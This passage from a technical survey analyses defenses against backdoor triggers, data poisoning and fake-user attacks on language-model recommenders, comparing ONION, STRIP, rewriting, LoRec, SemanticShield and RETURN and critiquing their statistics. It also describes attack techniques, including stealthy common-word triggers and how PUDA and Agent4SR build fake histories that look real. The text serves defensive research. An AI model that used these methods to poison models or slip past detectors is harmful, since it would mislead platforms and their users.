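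ONION deletes words that make a text less fluent. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) explains that ONION computes the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole text and the perplexity *p*ᵢ of the text without word *i*. It deletes word *i* if the suspicion score *f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ exceeds a threshold.

This works better on sentences than on titles. Suppose a title has *n* tokens and a perplexity of *P*, and the attacker adds a one-token trigger at the end. If the language model gives the trigger a probability of *q*, the new perplexity is

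$$p_0=P^{\,n/(n+1)}\,q^{-1/(n+1)},$$

which is greater than *P* only if 1/*q* is greater than *P*. In a sentence with a perplexity of 50, any trigger with a probability below 1 in 50 therefore gets a positive score. In a beauty title with a perplexity of 612, the average that Zhang and colleagues measured for that category, the trigger has to be rarer than 1 in 612.

Unpoisoned titles also contain rare words. A hypothetical example is a four-token beauty title of average perplexity that ends in a brand name with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The example assumes that deleting one word does not change the probabilities of the others. The table gives the suspicion scores for two possible triggers.

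| Trigger added to the title | Score of the trigger | Score of the brand name |
|---|---|---|
| Random string, probability 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,076 | 387 |
| Ordinary word, probability 1 in 1,000 | 63 | 266 |

With a threshold of 500, ONION would delete the random string and keep the brand. Any threshold that made it delete the ordinary word would also make it delete the brand. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports a similar weakness for full sentences. When the attack preserved the sentence's syntax, ONION missed many more poisoned texts than it caught.

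*STRIP* (2019) introduced a defense of the same name, and *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes how it works on text. The defender makes several copies of an input, alters each one differently, and measures how much the outputs vary using entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of copies that lead to a given output. For ten copies, the entropy is 0 bits if they all lead to the same item and 2.3 bits if they lead to five items twice each. A trigger that survives the changes forces the same output every time, so low entropy suggests an attack.

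In a recommender, low entropy can also mean that the user has clear tastes. Someone who listens to only one kind of metal may get the same band whatever else changes in the prompt. Changing the prompt can also delete the trigger from some copies, which raises the entropy and hides the attack. Like smoothing, STRIP runs the model once for each copy, so ten copies take ten runs per recommendation.

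In paraphrasing, a language model rewords the titles before the recommender reads them. A meaningless string tends to disappear, because a rewording can preserve the title's meaning without it. The rest of the title changes too, which is a serious problem in the Last.fm data, where the titles are artists' names and a reworded name may no longer identify the artist.

### Attack success and quality in one score

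Ning and colleagues combine the change in the attack success rate (ASR) and the change in the hit ratio (H, here H@1) in one score:

$$S=\frac{1+(\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}})-(\text{H}_{\text{before}}-\text{H}_{\text{after}})}{2}.$$

"Before" refers to the poisoned recommender without the defense, and "after" to the same recommender with it. On the Last.fm data, with the trigger at the end of the title, P-Scanner lowered the attack success rate from 0.9918 to 0 and H@1 from 0.5041 to 0.4098. Its score is (1 + 0.9918 − 0.0943)/2 = 0.9488. Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate to 0.0450 and H@1 to 0.3009, so its score is (1 + 0.9468 − 0.2032)/2 = 0.8718.

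For comparison, the next table also includes using no defense and replacing the recommender with a random choice among 20 candidates, about the number in Liao and colleagues' tests.

| Defense | Attack success rate | H@1 | Share of H@1 lost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9918 | 0.5041 | 0% | 0.50 |
| P-Scanner | 0 | 0.4098 | 19% | 0.95 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.0450 | 0.3009 | 40% | 0.87 |
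| Random choice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.74 |

A score of 0.87 is only modestly better than the 0.74 that a useless recommender would get, and doing nothing would score 0.50. Recommendation quality affects the score less than stopping the attack does, because H@1 started at only 0.50. Losing all of it lowers the score by 0.25, while stopping the attack raises it by almost 0.5.

A fairer score would average the share of attack success removed and the share of H@1 kept. P-Scanner would still come first with 0.91, but paraphrasing would fall well behind with 0.78, and random choice would get 0.52, hardly better than the 0.50 for no defense.

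After paraphrasing, the attack still succeeded in 4.5% of cases, but the trigger had probably stopped working. If the recommender's wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 19 candidates, each would be chosen in 3.7% of cases, so the attacker's item did about as well as any other wrong candidate. P-Scanner reduced the attack success rate to zero by removing the item from the list. Removal may be fitting for a merchant who bought a trigger, but the scanner also removes the items of honest artists it flags by mistake.

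### A test with 122 cases

Liao and colleagues reserve a tenth of the 1,220 Last.fm histories for testing, which makes 122 cases. The rates in Ning and colleagues' experiment are consistent with 122 cases. An attack success rate of 0.9918 is 121 out of 122, and P-Scanner's H@1 of 0.4098 is 50 out of 122. The rates count only valid answers (those that name one of the candidates), so some have smaller denominators. The undefended H@1 is 61 out of 121, and H@1 with paraphrasing is 34 out of 113.

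With so few cases, chance matters. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 4.5 percentage points for the undefended H@1. Its 95% interval runs from 42% to 59%. Treating the runs as separate samples gives these intervals for the differences:

- P-Scanner lowers H@1 by 9 points, with an interval from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 22.
- Paraphrasing lowers it by 20 points, with an interval from 8 to 33.
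- P-Scanner's H@1 is 11 points higher than that of paraphrasing, with an interval from 1 point lower to 23 higher.

The true uncertainty is probably smaller because all the runs used the same test cases, but calculating how much smaller would require the case-by-case results. The effect on the attack is far too large to be due to chance, but zero successes in 122 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.5%.

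Excluding invalid answers also makes paraphrasing look better. Paraphrasing produced nine invalid answers, perhaps because the model gave an artist's original name when the list contained only the reworded one. Counting these as failures lowers H@1 from 0.50 to 0.28, a 44% drop.

The drop in correct answers gives a rough estimate of P-Scanner's false-positive rate. The recommender had 61 correct answers without the scanner and 50 with it. Since the scanner only removes candidates, it probably removed the correct artist in at least 11 of those 61 cases, or 18%. GuardAgent's false-positive rate on product titles was 3%. If 18% held for the whole catalogue of 4,606 artists, P-Scanner would hide about 830 of them from every user. Artists' names may be especially hard to check, since many genuine ones look like random strings.

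### When the trigger is an ordinary word

P-Scanner did much worse when Ning and colleagues used the word "Ethereal" as the trigger, again at the end of the names in the Last.fm data. The attack still succeeded 52% of the time with P-Scanner and 43% with paraphrasing. The two results are too close to tell which defense was better at this sample size. If the undefended attack succeeded almost every time, as it did with the other trigger, P-Scanner missed about half of the altered names.

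"Ethereal" could plausibly appear in a band's name, so the scanner has little basis for flagging it. Paraphrasing may also fail because a faithful rewording may keep the word's meaning, either by leaving the word in place or by using a close synonym that may also trigger the backdoor.

Triggers can be even less conspicuous. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) trained general language models to recommend a chosen brand, such as McDonald's, whenever a question contained the phrase "fast food". *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* notes that a trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence pattern, which can't be removed by deleting a single word.

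Common words have drawbacks as triggers, though. If legitimate titles also contain the word, the clean training data include many cases in which users passed over such items, which weakens the backdoor. The backdoor would also promote other sellers' items, which the platform might notice. The best trigger for an attacker is probably a word that looks natural but rarely appears in the catalogue.

### Rewriting titles when there is no trigger

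Most sellers have no backdoor to exploit and can only choose words that an ordinary recommender favors. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct manipulated titles, and the correction worked far better on typos than on word swaps. The table shows the share of the extra exposure that correction removed in each of their three product categories, calculated from their results.

| Attack | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
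|---|---|---|---|
| DeepwordBug (typos) | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 86% | 88% | 77% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 3% | 35% | 20% |
| BertAttack (words that fit the context) | 28% | 29% | 24% |

A misspelled word usually has one obvious correction, so the rewriter can restore the original title. It is much harder to work out that "Waist" in a guitar title used to be "Size". A current model would probably correct more of these odd substitutions than GPT-3.5 did, but even a strong model has no reason to change a synonym that fits the title.

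Overall recommendation quality hardly changed in this experiment, but the researchers describe rewriting only the manipulated titles. A platform does not know which titles those are, so it would have to rewrite every title or first use a detector to find them. The losses from paraphrasing artists' names suggest that rewriting every title can considerably reduce recommendation quality, at least where titles are mostly names. A rewriter that only corrects errors should do less damage than one that rewords the whole title.

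Rewriting works best against attacks that depend on exact characters. A backdoor triggered by "5v" needs that string, and almost any rewording removes it. A persuasive title influences the recommender through its meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. If a seller falsely calls a soap "quad-milled", a faithful paraphrase will repeat the false claim in other words. Better paraphrasing could therefore weaken the defense against this kind of attack.

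Zhao and colleagues' attack is of this kind. A language model rewrites the target's title to imitate items that the recommender already favors, while keeping it fluent and faithful to the product. The rewritten title has no error to correct or fixed string to remove.

Paraphrasing can still disturb such an attack if the attacker searched for one particular wording. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested this on language models that score scientific papers. The attack reworded a paper's abstract, without changing its content, until the model gave it a higher score. Paraphrasing the abstract again removed only part of the gain. Paraphrasing probably has a similar effect on word swaps, removing the part of the gain that depends on exact wording but leaving the part that comes from the new meaning.

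### Rewriting the training data

Rewriting can also happen before fine-tuning, so that the model never learns the trigger. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on general language models poisoned to answer harmful requests. One reason they give for rewriting this early is that backdoors have survived later safety training in other experiments.

Open-book benign rewriting handles one training example at a time. It turns the example into a vector and retrieves the three most similar texts from a collection of safe ones. A rewriting model then receives the example, the three safe texts, and an instruction to remove harmful content. Fine-tuning uses only the rewritten versions. "Open-book" refers to the safe texts, which a "closed-book" rewriter doesn't receive.

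Halloran and Bhatt also prove a theorem about the safe texts. They assume that a rewriter is in one of two hidden states, benign (*B*) or malicious (*M*), and that its context affects the output only by making one state more likely than the other. If *c*⁻ is the context without the safe texts *b* and *c*⁺ the context with them, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(B\mid c^+)}{p(M\mid c^+)}=\frac{p(b\mid B)}{p(b\mid M)}\cdot\frac{p(B\mid c^-)}{p(M\mid c^-)}.$$

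If safe texts are more probable in the benign state than in the malicious one, the first ratio on the right is greater than 1, so adding them makes the benign state more likely. For example, if the two states are equally likely at first and the ratio is 3, the probability of the benign state rises from 50% to 75%. If the rewriter produces safe text 90% of the time in the benign state and 20% of the time in the malicious one, the chance of a safe output rises from 55% to 72.5%.

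The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Halloran and Bhatt infer that the ratio exceeds 1 because the texts come from a safe collection, but this is an assumption about how the rewriter responds to those texts. They also state that open-book rewriting is strictly more likely to produce safe text, while their proof shows only that it is at least as likely. A strict improvement requires the benign state to produce safe text more often than the malicious one, and they assume only that it does so at least as often. The theorem also does not bound how often an attack succeeds after fine-tuning, so it is not a certificate.

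The assumption may be hard to meet for product listings. Honest sellers also write promotional text, so a set of honest listings might be only slightly more probable in the benign state. With a ratio of 1.1 instead of 3, the probability of the benign state would rise from 50% to 52%.

Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four models on data containing five kinds of backdoor, with fixed triggers such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024". Half of the 800 training examples were poisoned. In another experiment, 2% of 5,000 examples were harmful but contained no trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate over the four models, which is roughly how often the models complied with harmful requests.

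| Treatment of the training data | Fixed triggers | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41% | 62% |
| Rewriting for security and relevance | 43% | 44% |
| Closed-book rewriting | 40% | 60% |
| Open-book rewriting | 31% | 31% |

Plain paraphrasing reduced the attack's success by nearly half when there was a trigger, but by only about a tenth when there was none. For Llama-3.1-8B, attack success without a trigger was 72% before paraphrasing and 73% after. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the share of poisoned data, but the contrast fits the explanation that paraphrasing changes the exact wording a trigger depends on while keeping the text's meaning.

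Compared with closed-book rewriting, which uses no safe texts, open-book rewriting lowered attack success by 9 percentage points for fixed triggers and by 29 points for poison without triggers. The wording of the instruction also mattered, since rewriting for security and relevance used no safe texts and still did much better than closed-book rewriting on poison without triggers. Open-book rewriting did not fully restore the models, whose average attack success was 13% before the poisoning without triggers.

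Open-book rewriting also did better than the defenses that act during or after training. CROW, which changes the training method, left an average attack success rate of 69% for fixed triggers. CleanGen, which filters the model's output during generation, left 49% and multiplied the total running time by seven. Open-book rewriting added 38% to the running time. It took 1.13 minutes for the 800 examples on one GPU, so a catalogue of a million short listings would take about a day.

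Open-book rewriting did not lower any model's average score on seven general benchmarks. Closed-book rewriting and plain paraphrasing slightly lowered the average of one of the four models. Rewriting could harm a recommender more, because it has to recognize particular products and artists. Some of the 40% loss from paraphrasing artists' names may have arisen because the recommender was trained on the original names and then given new ones. A platform could avoid that mismatch by rewriting each title once and using the same version in training and in every later prompt. It would still lose any information about an artist that the language model had already learned to associate with the original name.

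A recommender's rewriter would also need a different instruction, because Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter targets harmful content and a promotional title is rarely harmful in that sense. The platform could instruct it to write a neutral description and supply listings from trusted sellers as examples. Unlike plain paraphrasing, this would change the meaning of persuasive text, but it could also delete true statements that help customers choose.

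An insider who controls fine-tuning can skip the rewriting, and rewriting does not always stop outsiders either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference in language models, and it survived even when another model paraphrased every answer in the training data. The AlignPoison attack by Zhang and colleagues adds fake histories without changing item text, so a platform that rewrote every title would still train on the fake histories.

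## Experiments on filtering and repairing user histories

A platform can also defend itself by examining user histories and then removing suspicious users before training, giving them less weight during training, or repairing each history just before the recommender uses it. Two filters have done well in published tests, but both tests used conventional recommenders, and most of the fake users had chosen items without regard to what the items were. In most experiments on language-model recommenders, a repair method restored about half of the accuracy lost to an attack, but it also lowered average accuracy on clean histories in five of six tests.

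### Giving suspicious users less weight

*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of a language model against fake users. The method protects sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. For each user *u*, it estimates the probability *p*ᵤ that the account is fake.

LoRec uses both the recommender and Llama 2 to estimate how likely a user is to be a fraudster. It pairs the vector of each item in the user's history with the recommender's prediction at that point, and a small network summarizes the pairs. Llama 2 receives the titles and categories of the user's items, with a request to assess how likely the user is to be a fraudster. LoRec takes a vector from Llama 2's output rather than a written answer, and trains the small network to produce summaries that resemble that vector.

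The network also needs labeled examples. The researchers simulate one kind of attack to get known fake users, and they label everyone already on the platform as honest, although some may not be. Since those labels are unreliable, LoRec removes nobody. It keeps a running score ξᵤ for each user, updates it from time to time during training, and turns it into a weight *w*ᵤ:

$$\xi_u \leftarrow \begin{cases}\xi_u-1 & \text{if } p_u>\bar p\\[4pt] \xi_u+\dfrac{N_{\text{above}}}{N_{\text{below}}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad w_u=\frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\xi_0)}.$$

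Here *p̄* is the average of *p*ᵤ over all users, *N*-above is the number of users whose *p*ᵤ is above that average, and *N*-below is the number of other users. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, as before. All users start from the same score ξ₀, so every weight starts at 1. Training multiplies each user's loss by that user's weight.

Suppose ξ₀ is 0 and 20 of 100 users are above the average at each update. Each of these suspects loses 1 point, and everyone else gains 0.25. After five updates, a user who was above the average every time has a score of −5 and a weight of 0.013, which almost removes them. A user who was never above it has a weight of 1.55. A user who was above it once has regained the lost point and has a weight of 1 again, so occasionally suspecting an honest user does no lasting harm unless the mistake is repeated.

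Some users will be above the average even on a platform with no fake accounts, because the estimates always vary. On news data without an attack, LoRec did not lower overall accuracy. The hit ratio (H@10) was 11.33% with LoRec and 11.29% without it, but this average does not show how well the recommender served the users it had learned least from.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average score of the fake users falls with every update. The proof assumes that the detector works, meaning that fake users have a higher average *p*ᵤ than honest ones, and it does not establish a limit on what an attack can achieve.

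In the experiments, fake users equal to 1% of the real ones promoted five very unpopular items. Without an attack, no user had these items in their top 50. The table shows the share of users who had them there after each attack, on Amazon data about video games. "Random" fake users choose the target item and random others, while "Bandwagon" users choose the target item and popular ones. DP and Rev use optimization to find the most effective histories. LoRec and GraphRfi, an older detector, received only Bandwagon users as labeled examples.

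| Defense | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89% | 0.90% | 0.46% | 0.86% |
| GraphRfi | 0.82% | 0.90% | 0.51% | 0.95% |
| Language model's judgment only | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.43% |
| LoRec | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

LoRec cut exposure by 88% to 92% for three of the attacks and by 78% for DP. DP builds its fake users' histories from a recommender's predictions, so their behavior is closer to what the recommender predicts. On Amazon's arts and crafts data, where the attacks reached 2% to 6% of users without a defense, LoRec again cut exposure by about 90% for Random and Bandwagon and by 78% for DP.

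The recommender in these tests was SASRec, a fairly small network that works on item vectors, and the language model was used only in the defense. A platform could apply the same weights when fine-tuning a language-model recommender by multiplying each training pair's loss by *w*ᵤ. But fine-tuning is short, so the weights have little time to fall. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their recommender for two passes through the data. With one update per pass, a user in the example above who was always under suspicion would still have a weight of 0.24.

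### Asking whether a history makes sense

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, use a language model more directly. It reads a user's history and decides whether a real person would have chosen these items. Reading every history on a large platform would be expensive, so two cheap tests come first:

- The similarity test flags users whose choices closely match those of at least one other user, because attackers often create many accounts from one recipe.
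- The popularity test flags users who choose an unusually large share of unpopular items.

Users who pass both tests count as genuine. For each remaining user, the language model receives the titles and descriptions of the items in that user's history and background on how real users of the platform behave.

The researchers first used Llama-3-70B for this task without training it further. They then trained a far smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training favors those with higher rewards. The model receives a reward for a correct verdict. Missing a fake user is penalized more than flagging a real one, which makes the model more likely to flag users as fake. Smaller rewards encourage numbered reasoning and a verdict that agrees with it.

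The next table gives detection and false-positive rates averaged over six attacks, with one fake user for every 100 genuine users. CBS is a 2015 detector that uses only behavioral data.

| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield (trained 1.5B model) | 100% / 0.07% | 99% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

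The small model probably beat one nearly 50 times its size because it had trained on labeled fake users from the same six attacks. It also caught 97% to 100% of the fake users from two attacks not in its training data. The rates are consistent with a test of only 60 fake users per attack, and a model that catches all 60 could still miss up to 5% in the long run.

False alarms matter here for the same reason as with listings. With 10,000 genuine clothing customers and 100 fake ones, SemanticShield would flag about 100 fake customers and 51 genuine ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. If only 10 customers were fake, about five-sixths would be wrong. The second case is closer to what Wang and colleagues expect, since they consider even 0.1% of all users an impractical number of fake accounts.

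Li and colleagues measured recommendation quality after removing the flagged users, but not how many people still saw the promoted items. The attacks had lowered quality only slightly. On clothing, H@50 fell from 2.57% to 2.47%, and SemanticShield raised it to 2.55%. The recommender was LightGCN, which learns from the network of users and items and does not use text.

An attacker who knew about the two stages could concentrate on evading the first, because histories that pass its low-compute tests never reach the language model. To pass, the fake accounts would need to differ from one another and choose mostly well-known items. In the film data, these tests flagged nearly all fake users over a wide range of thresholds, but none of the attackers was trying to avoid them.

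### Fake users made to look real

A language model can also write the fake users. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, Agent4SR. It uses GPT-4o-mini to invent people who would plausibly want the target item, giving each an age, a job, interests and shopping habits. It discards any who say they would not like the item and keeps a varied selection of the rest. Each invented person then looks through batches of products, picks and rates some of them, and writes reviews that can echo the target's selling points. For example, if the target is a computer screen sold as immersive, a review of a game controller might praise its "deeply immersive" feel.

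Two existing detectors, one trained on labeled examples and one not, did worse on Agent4SR's users than on those from any other attack in the comparison. Gu and colleagues note that most detectors were designed for ratings, so they don't use the reviews. A detector that reads text may do better. *TH-GNN* (2026) reports that removing text from its detector's input reduced detection of Agent4SR's users much more than detection of an older attack's users. Agent4SR again targeted conventional recommenders.

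The attack by Zhao and colleagues, PUDA, does target a language-model recommender. Besides rewriting the target's title, it builds fake histories in these steps:

1. The attacker trains a small copy of the recommender on a fifth of the real interactions, plus answers obtained by querying the real system.
2. Each fake history starts with a popular item.
3. The candidates for the next place are the copy's own top recommendations, the target items and the most popular tenth of a list of popular items.
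4. For each candidate, the attacker converts the history with that candidate added into a text vector, and keeps the candidate that brings the vector closest to the average of real users' histories.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the history is long enough.

There were 2% as many fake users as real ones. On Amazon beauty products, the share of users with a target item in their top ten rose almost fourfold, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. The data contain only 40,226 users, so if the percentages refer to all of them, about 800 fake accounts and the new titles put a target in the top ten of about 12 more users. On book data, no target entered anyone's top ten. The published procedure may partly explain this, since it adds the target to a fake history only if the target is the best match in step 4.

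Zhao and colleagues did not test any filter or other defense, so it is unknown how well PUDA's fake users would escape detection. These users' histories contain many popular items, so they should pass SemanticShield's popularity test. They also consist largely of items that a recommender would predict, as in the DP attack, which LoRec handled less well than the other attacks. However, every fake user follows the same rule toward the same average, so many may end up with similar lists and fail the similarity test.

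The average history may also represent a real person poorly. One customer may buy only nail polish and another only shampoo, and the average of their histories lies between the two. A fake history close to that average could contain a mix of many kinds of products, which might look odd to an auditor reading the titles. Researchers could test this by running PUDA's histories through the existing detectors.

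### General filters for fine-tuning data

Developers of language models other than recommenders also accept training examples from strangers, and Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether filters can find the malicious ones. The attacker wanted a model to reveal mathematics questions that other people had contributed to its training data. Each poisoning contribution paired a request for a question on some topic with a suitable question as the answer, alongside ordinary questions and solutions.

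The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones. They ran three anomaly detectors, which look for texts unlike the rest, on the prompts alone, the answers alone and the two together. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of the texts, which was about the true share of poison, a figure a real developer wouldn't know. Five of the nine combinations found no poisoned examples. The best combination, CVDD run on the answers alone, found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of its flags were correct.

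A language model acting as a judge did even worse. It found 4% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of its flags were correct, compared with 1.9% for random flagging.

The judge's instructions explain much of this. It had to check whether each example suited the task, answered the prompt, was safe, protected private information and respected safeguards. A sensible question about matrices passes all of these checks. The harm came from the habit that many examples together taught the model, which a judge cannot detect by reading one example at a time.

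Fake histories may also be hard to detect one at a time. A single history that ends in an obscure eyebrow pencil is unremarkable, but 800 new accounts that all choose the same pencil stand out. SemanticShield's similarity test compares users with each other, and its language model was trained on labeled attacks. Both are advantages over a judge that sees each history alone, but neither is certain to help against an attack that gives its fake users many different histories.

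### Repairing a history before each recommendation

A real customer's history can also contain misleading items. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) gives the example of clickbait, where an enticing picture and title attract a click from someone who has no interest in the product, and the click becomes part of the history that the recommender reads. The paper's method, RETURN, looks for items that do not fit and deletes or replaces them. The same three researchers developed P-Scanner, which removes candidates whose titles contain a trigger, whereas RETURN edits only the history.

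RETURN first counts which items occur together in a large collection of other users' histories. It keeps a separate co-occurrence graph for each distance, so one graph records neighboring items, another records items two places apart, and so on. Let *C*(*i*, *j*) be the number of times items *i* and *j* occur at the distance that separates them in the customer's history. The score of item *i* is

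$$A_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C(i,j)}{\sum_z C(i,z)},$$

where *j* runs over the other items in the history and *z* over the whole catalogue. Each fraction is the share of item *i*'s companions at that distance that were item *j*. A low score means that the item rarely appears in such company.

Suppose a customer has clicked on a skirt, a tie and a pair of heels, in that order. The counts below are invented.

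| Pair | Distance | Times together | Share for the first item | Share for the second item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skirt and tie | 1 | 2 | 2 of 200 = 0.01 | 2 of 100 = 0.02 |
| Tie and heels | 1 | 1 | 1 of 100 = 0.01 | 1 of 100 = 0.01 |
| Skirt and heels | 2 | 40 | 40 of 200 = 0.20 | 40 of 160 = 0.25 |

The skirt scores 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, the heels score 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, and the tie scores 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The tie is therefore most likely to be the inserted item. RETURN would delete it if its score were zero. Because the score is low but not zero, RETURN replaces the tie to keep the history from becoming too short to be useful.

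The replacement is the item that best fits the remaining ones, with more weight on those that scored higher. Here the skirt scored 0.21 and the heels 0.26. If handbags make up 15% of the items next to skirts and 20% of those next to heels, a handbag gets 0.21 × 0.15 + 0.26 × 0.20 ≈ 0.084. A belt, with 20% and 5%, gets 0.055. The repaired history is therefore skirt, handbag, heels.

RETURN cannot determine how many items in a history are false, so it makes ten repaired copies, changing a randomly drawn number of items in each, and takes a vote among the ten resulting recommendations. The number of changed items averages 3.5 and is usually three or four. Unlike the provable voting methods discussed next, this vote has no certificate.

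### Results against CheatAgent

Ning and colleagues tested RETURN against CheatAgent, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. In CheatAgent, a language model picks up to three items and inserts them where they most damage a user's recommendations. The attack does not promote a particular item, so the results measure how much accuracy RETURN restores, not how far it pushes an attacker's product down the list.

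Most of the experiments used P5, a language model that takes histories as text but identifies each item only by a number. The table gives H@5 for one of the two ways of numbering items that the researchers tried. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of users who must be under attack before repairing everyone's history does more good than harm.

| Data | Clean history | Attacked | Attacked, then repaired | Clean, then repaired | Break-even share |
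|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 21.2% | 6.5% | 13.8% | 16.8% | 37% |
| Music | 4.0% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 18% |
| Taobao (shopping) | 14.2% | 8.6% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 61% |

RETURN recovered about half of the lost accuracy on all three datasets. With items numbered at random, it recovered 80% of the loss on films and 48% on Taobao. The attack hardly worked on music with that numbering, so there was little to recover.

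Other defenses did less well than RETURN. On films, with the same numbering as in the table, deleting random items from each of ten copies of the history and voting gave an H@5 of 9.2%. Paraphrasing gave 6.3%, slightly worse than no defense. Deleting the three items with the highest perplexity gave 13.0%, close to RETURN's 13.8%. Perplexity failed on product titles because genuine titles are hard to predict. It may work better here because the items are numbers and the unit of comparison is a whole choice. On Taobao, however, it helped much less than RETURN.

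The co-occurrence counts matter more on films than on Taobao. Replacing the graphs with random ones almost eliminated RETURN's benefit on films, with H@5 falling to 7.5%. On Taobao, random graphs still produced more than half of the improvement, so much of the gain there came from changing some items and taking a vote.

The attack also reduced the AUC of TALLRec, which takes film titles as input, and RETURN then raised it. TALLRec is the better test of a recommender that uses item text, but the researchers could run it only on films because the music and shopping data have no ratings to separate liked items from disliked ones.

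CheatAgent is a worst case. When the researchers instead inserted three random items into the music histories, H@5 fell only from 4.0% to 3.8%. Repairing clean music histories with RETURN lowered H@5 by the same amount. The music rates are consistent with about 1,090 test users, so each drop amounts to three correct recommendations and could be chance. Still, clickbait that only adds irrelevant items may do no more damage than RETURN does to clean histories.

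### Honest users with unusual tastes

RETURN lowers accuracy on clean histories because it always changes the lowest-scoring items, even when every item is genuine. H@5 fell by 21% on the film data and 29% on Taobao. The researchers describe performance on clean histories as almost maintained, which fits the music data but not the film or Taobao data.

On all four quality measures, the Taobao figure matches the published result for attacked histories that RETURN repaired without voting, so one of the two may be a copying error. The figures for randomly numbered items do not match in this way, and accuracy on clean Taobao histories still fell by 25% with those items.

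Users with more than one interest probably lose the most. For example, a father might play heavy metal for himself and a few songs for his daughter. The children's songs rarely occur near metal in other people's histories, so they get the lowest scores. If there are three of them, RETURN may remove them all, and the service would stop recommending music for the daughter. Two people who share an account would have the same problem.

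RETURN also deletes new items from the histories of their first customers, because these items have not yet been recorded alongside others and so score zero. Better handling of such cold-start items is one of the main reasons to use a language-model recommender, and deleting them loses part of that benefit.

To check whether recommendations stayed personal, Ning and colleagues compared the items recommended before and after repair. About 87% of the items appeared in both sets, and the overall variety hardly changed. But both measures pool the recommendations for all users, so they would be the same if RETURN swapped the metal recommended to metal fans with the children's songs recommended to families.

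The filters have a similar weakness. SemanticShield wrongly flagged only 0.51% of honest clothing customers on average. But if they all belonged to a group with unusual tastes that made up 5% of customers, about 10% of that group would be flagged. LoRec could give the same people almost no weight, so the recommender would learn little from anyone like them. Reporting accuracy and false alarms separately for users with rare combinations of items would show whether this happens.

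A platform could limit the harm from RETURN by repairing a history only when some item scores far below the others. It would then have to choose a threshold, which RETURN avoids because the number of false items is unknown. A cautious threshold would alter fewer honest users' histories but let more inserted items through.

### When the model or the graph is already poisoned

RETURN assumes that the recommender was trained on good data, so it changes only the prompt and not the model's weights. Suppose an attacker has used fake histories, as in the AlignPoison attack, to teach the recommender to suggest a target item after a certain popular item. When a real customer has just bought the popular item, RETURN could stop the recommendation only by removing a genuine purchase from the customer's history. RETURN could also expose more customers to the attack. It is likely to choose popular items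 as replacements because they often appear alongside other items, and if it puts this popular item last in someone else's history, that person may see the target too.

RETURN cannot stop a backdoor trigger in a candidate's title either, because it edits only the history. Ning and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that clean the training data, which is sensible but leaves the harder part of the work to those methods.

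Fake histories can also corrupt the co-occurrence graph. In the experiments, RETURN built its graphs from the recommender's own training set, so an attacker who poisoned that set would also have poisoned the graphs. Rare items are the easiest to disguise, because the formula divides by the item's number of neighbors. Suppose the tie in the earlier example is new, with five recorded neighbors and no skirt among them. If two fake users each click on a skirt and then the tie, skirts make up 2 of its 7 neighbors. The tie's score is then 0.29, higher than that of the skirt or the heels, and RETURN would keep it.

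Getting RETURN to insert an item is harder. A replacement's score depends on how often it appears next to the skirt and the heels, which already appear with many other items. The attacker would need about 30 fake histories just to make the item appear next to the skirt as often as the handbag does, which is still a small number for someone who can create hundreds of accounts.

The researchers tested RETURN with damaged graphs on the music data. Adding noise to the histories behind the graphs, at levels of 15% and 30%, did not reduce its benefit, and H@5 after repair rose slightly, from 2.7% to 2.9%. Deleting 15% of the items lowered H@5 to 1.7%, not far above the 1.4% without any defense. However, the added noise was spread over the whole catalogue and, as far as the description shows, did not favor a particular product. Two fake histories aimed at one new item would change its score far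 more than a large amount of scattered noise, but the experiment did not include such an attack. A platform could make this attack harder by building the graphs only from long-standing accounts with verified purchases, though new items would then have fewer counts.

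## Experiments on adversarial and robust fine-tuning

Besides cleaning its data, a platform can train the recommender to resist manipulation. Researchers have hardly tested this on language-model recommenders. The closest large experiment used short-video rankers that take covers and titles as input. Training on realistic edits cut the attack's average effect by 44%, but recommendation quality fell by 14%. Other results from the same study suggest that a similar reduction is possible with a much smaller loss of quality.

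### Training on the worst alteration

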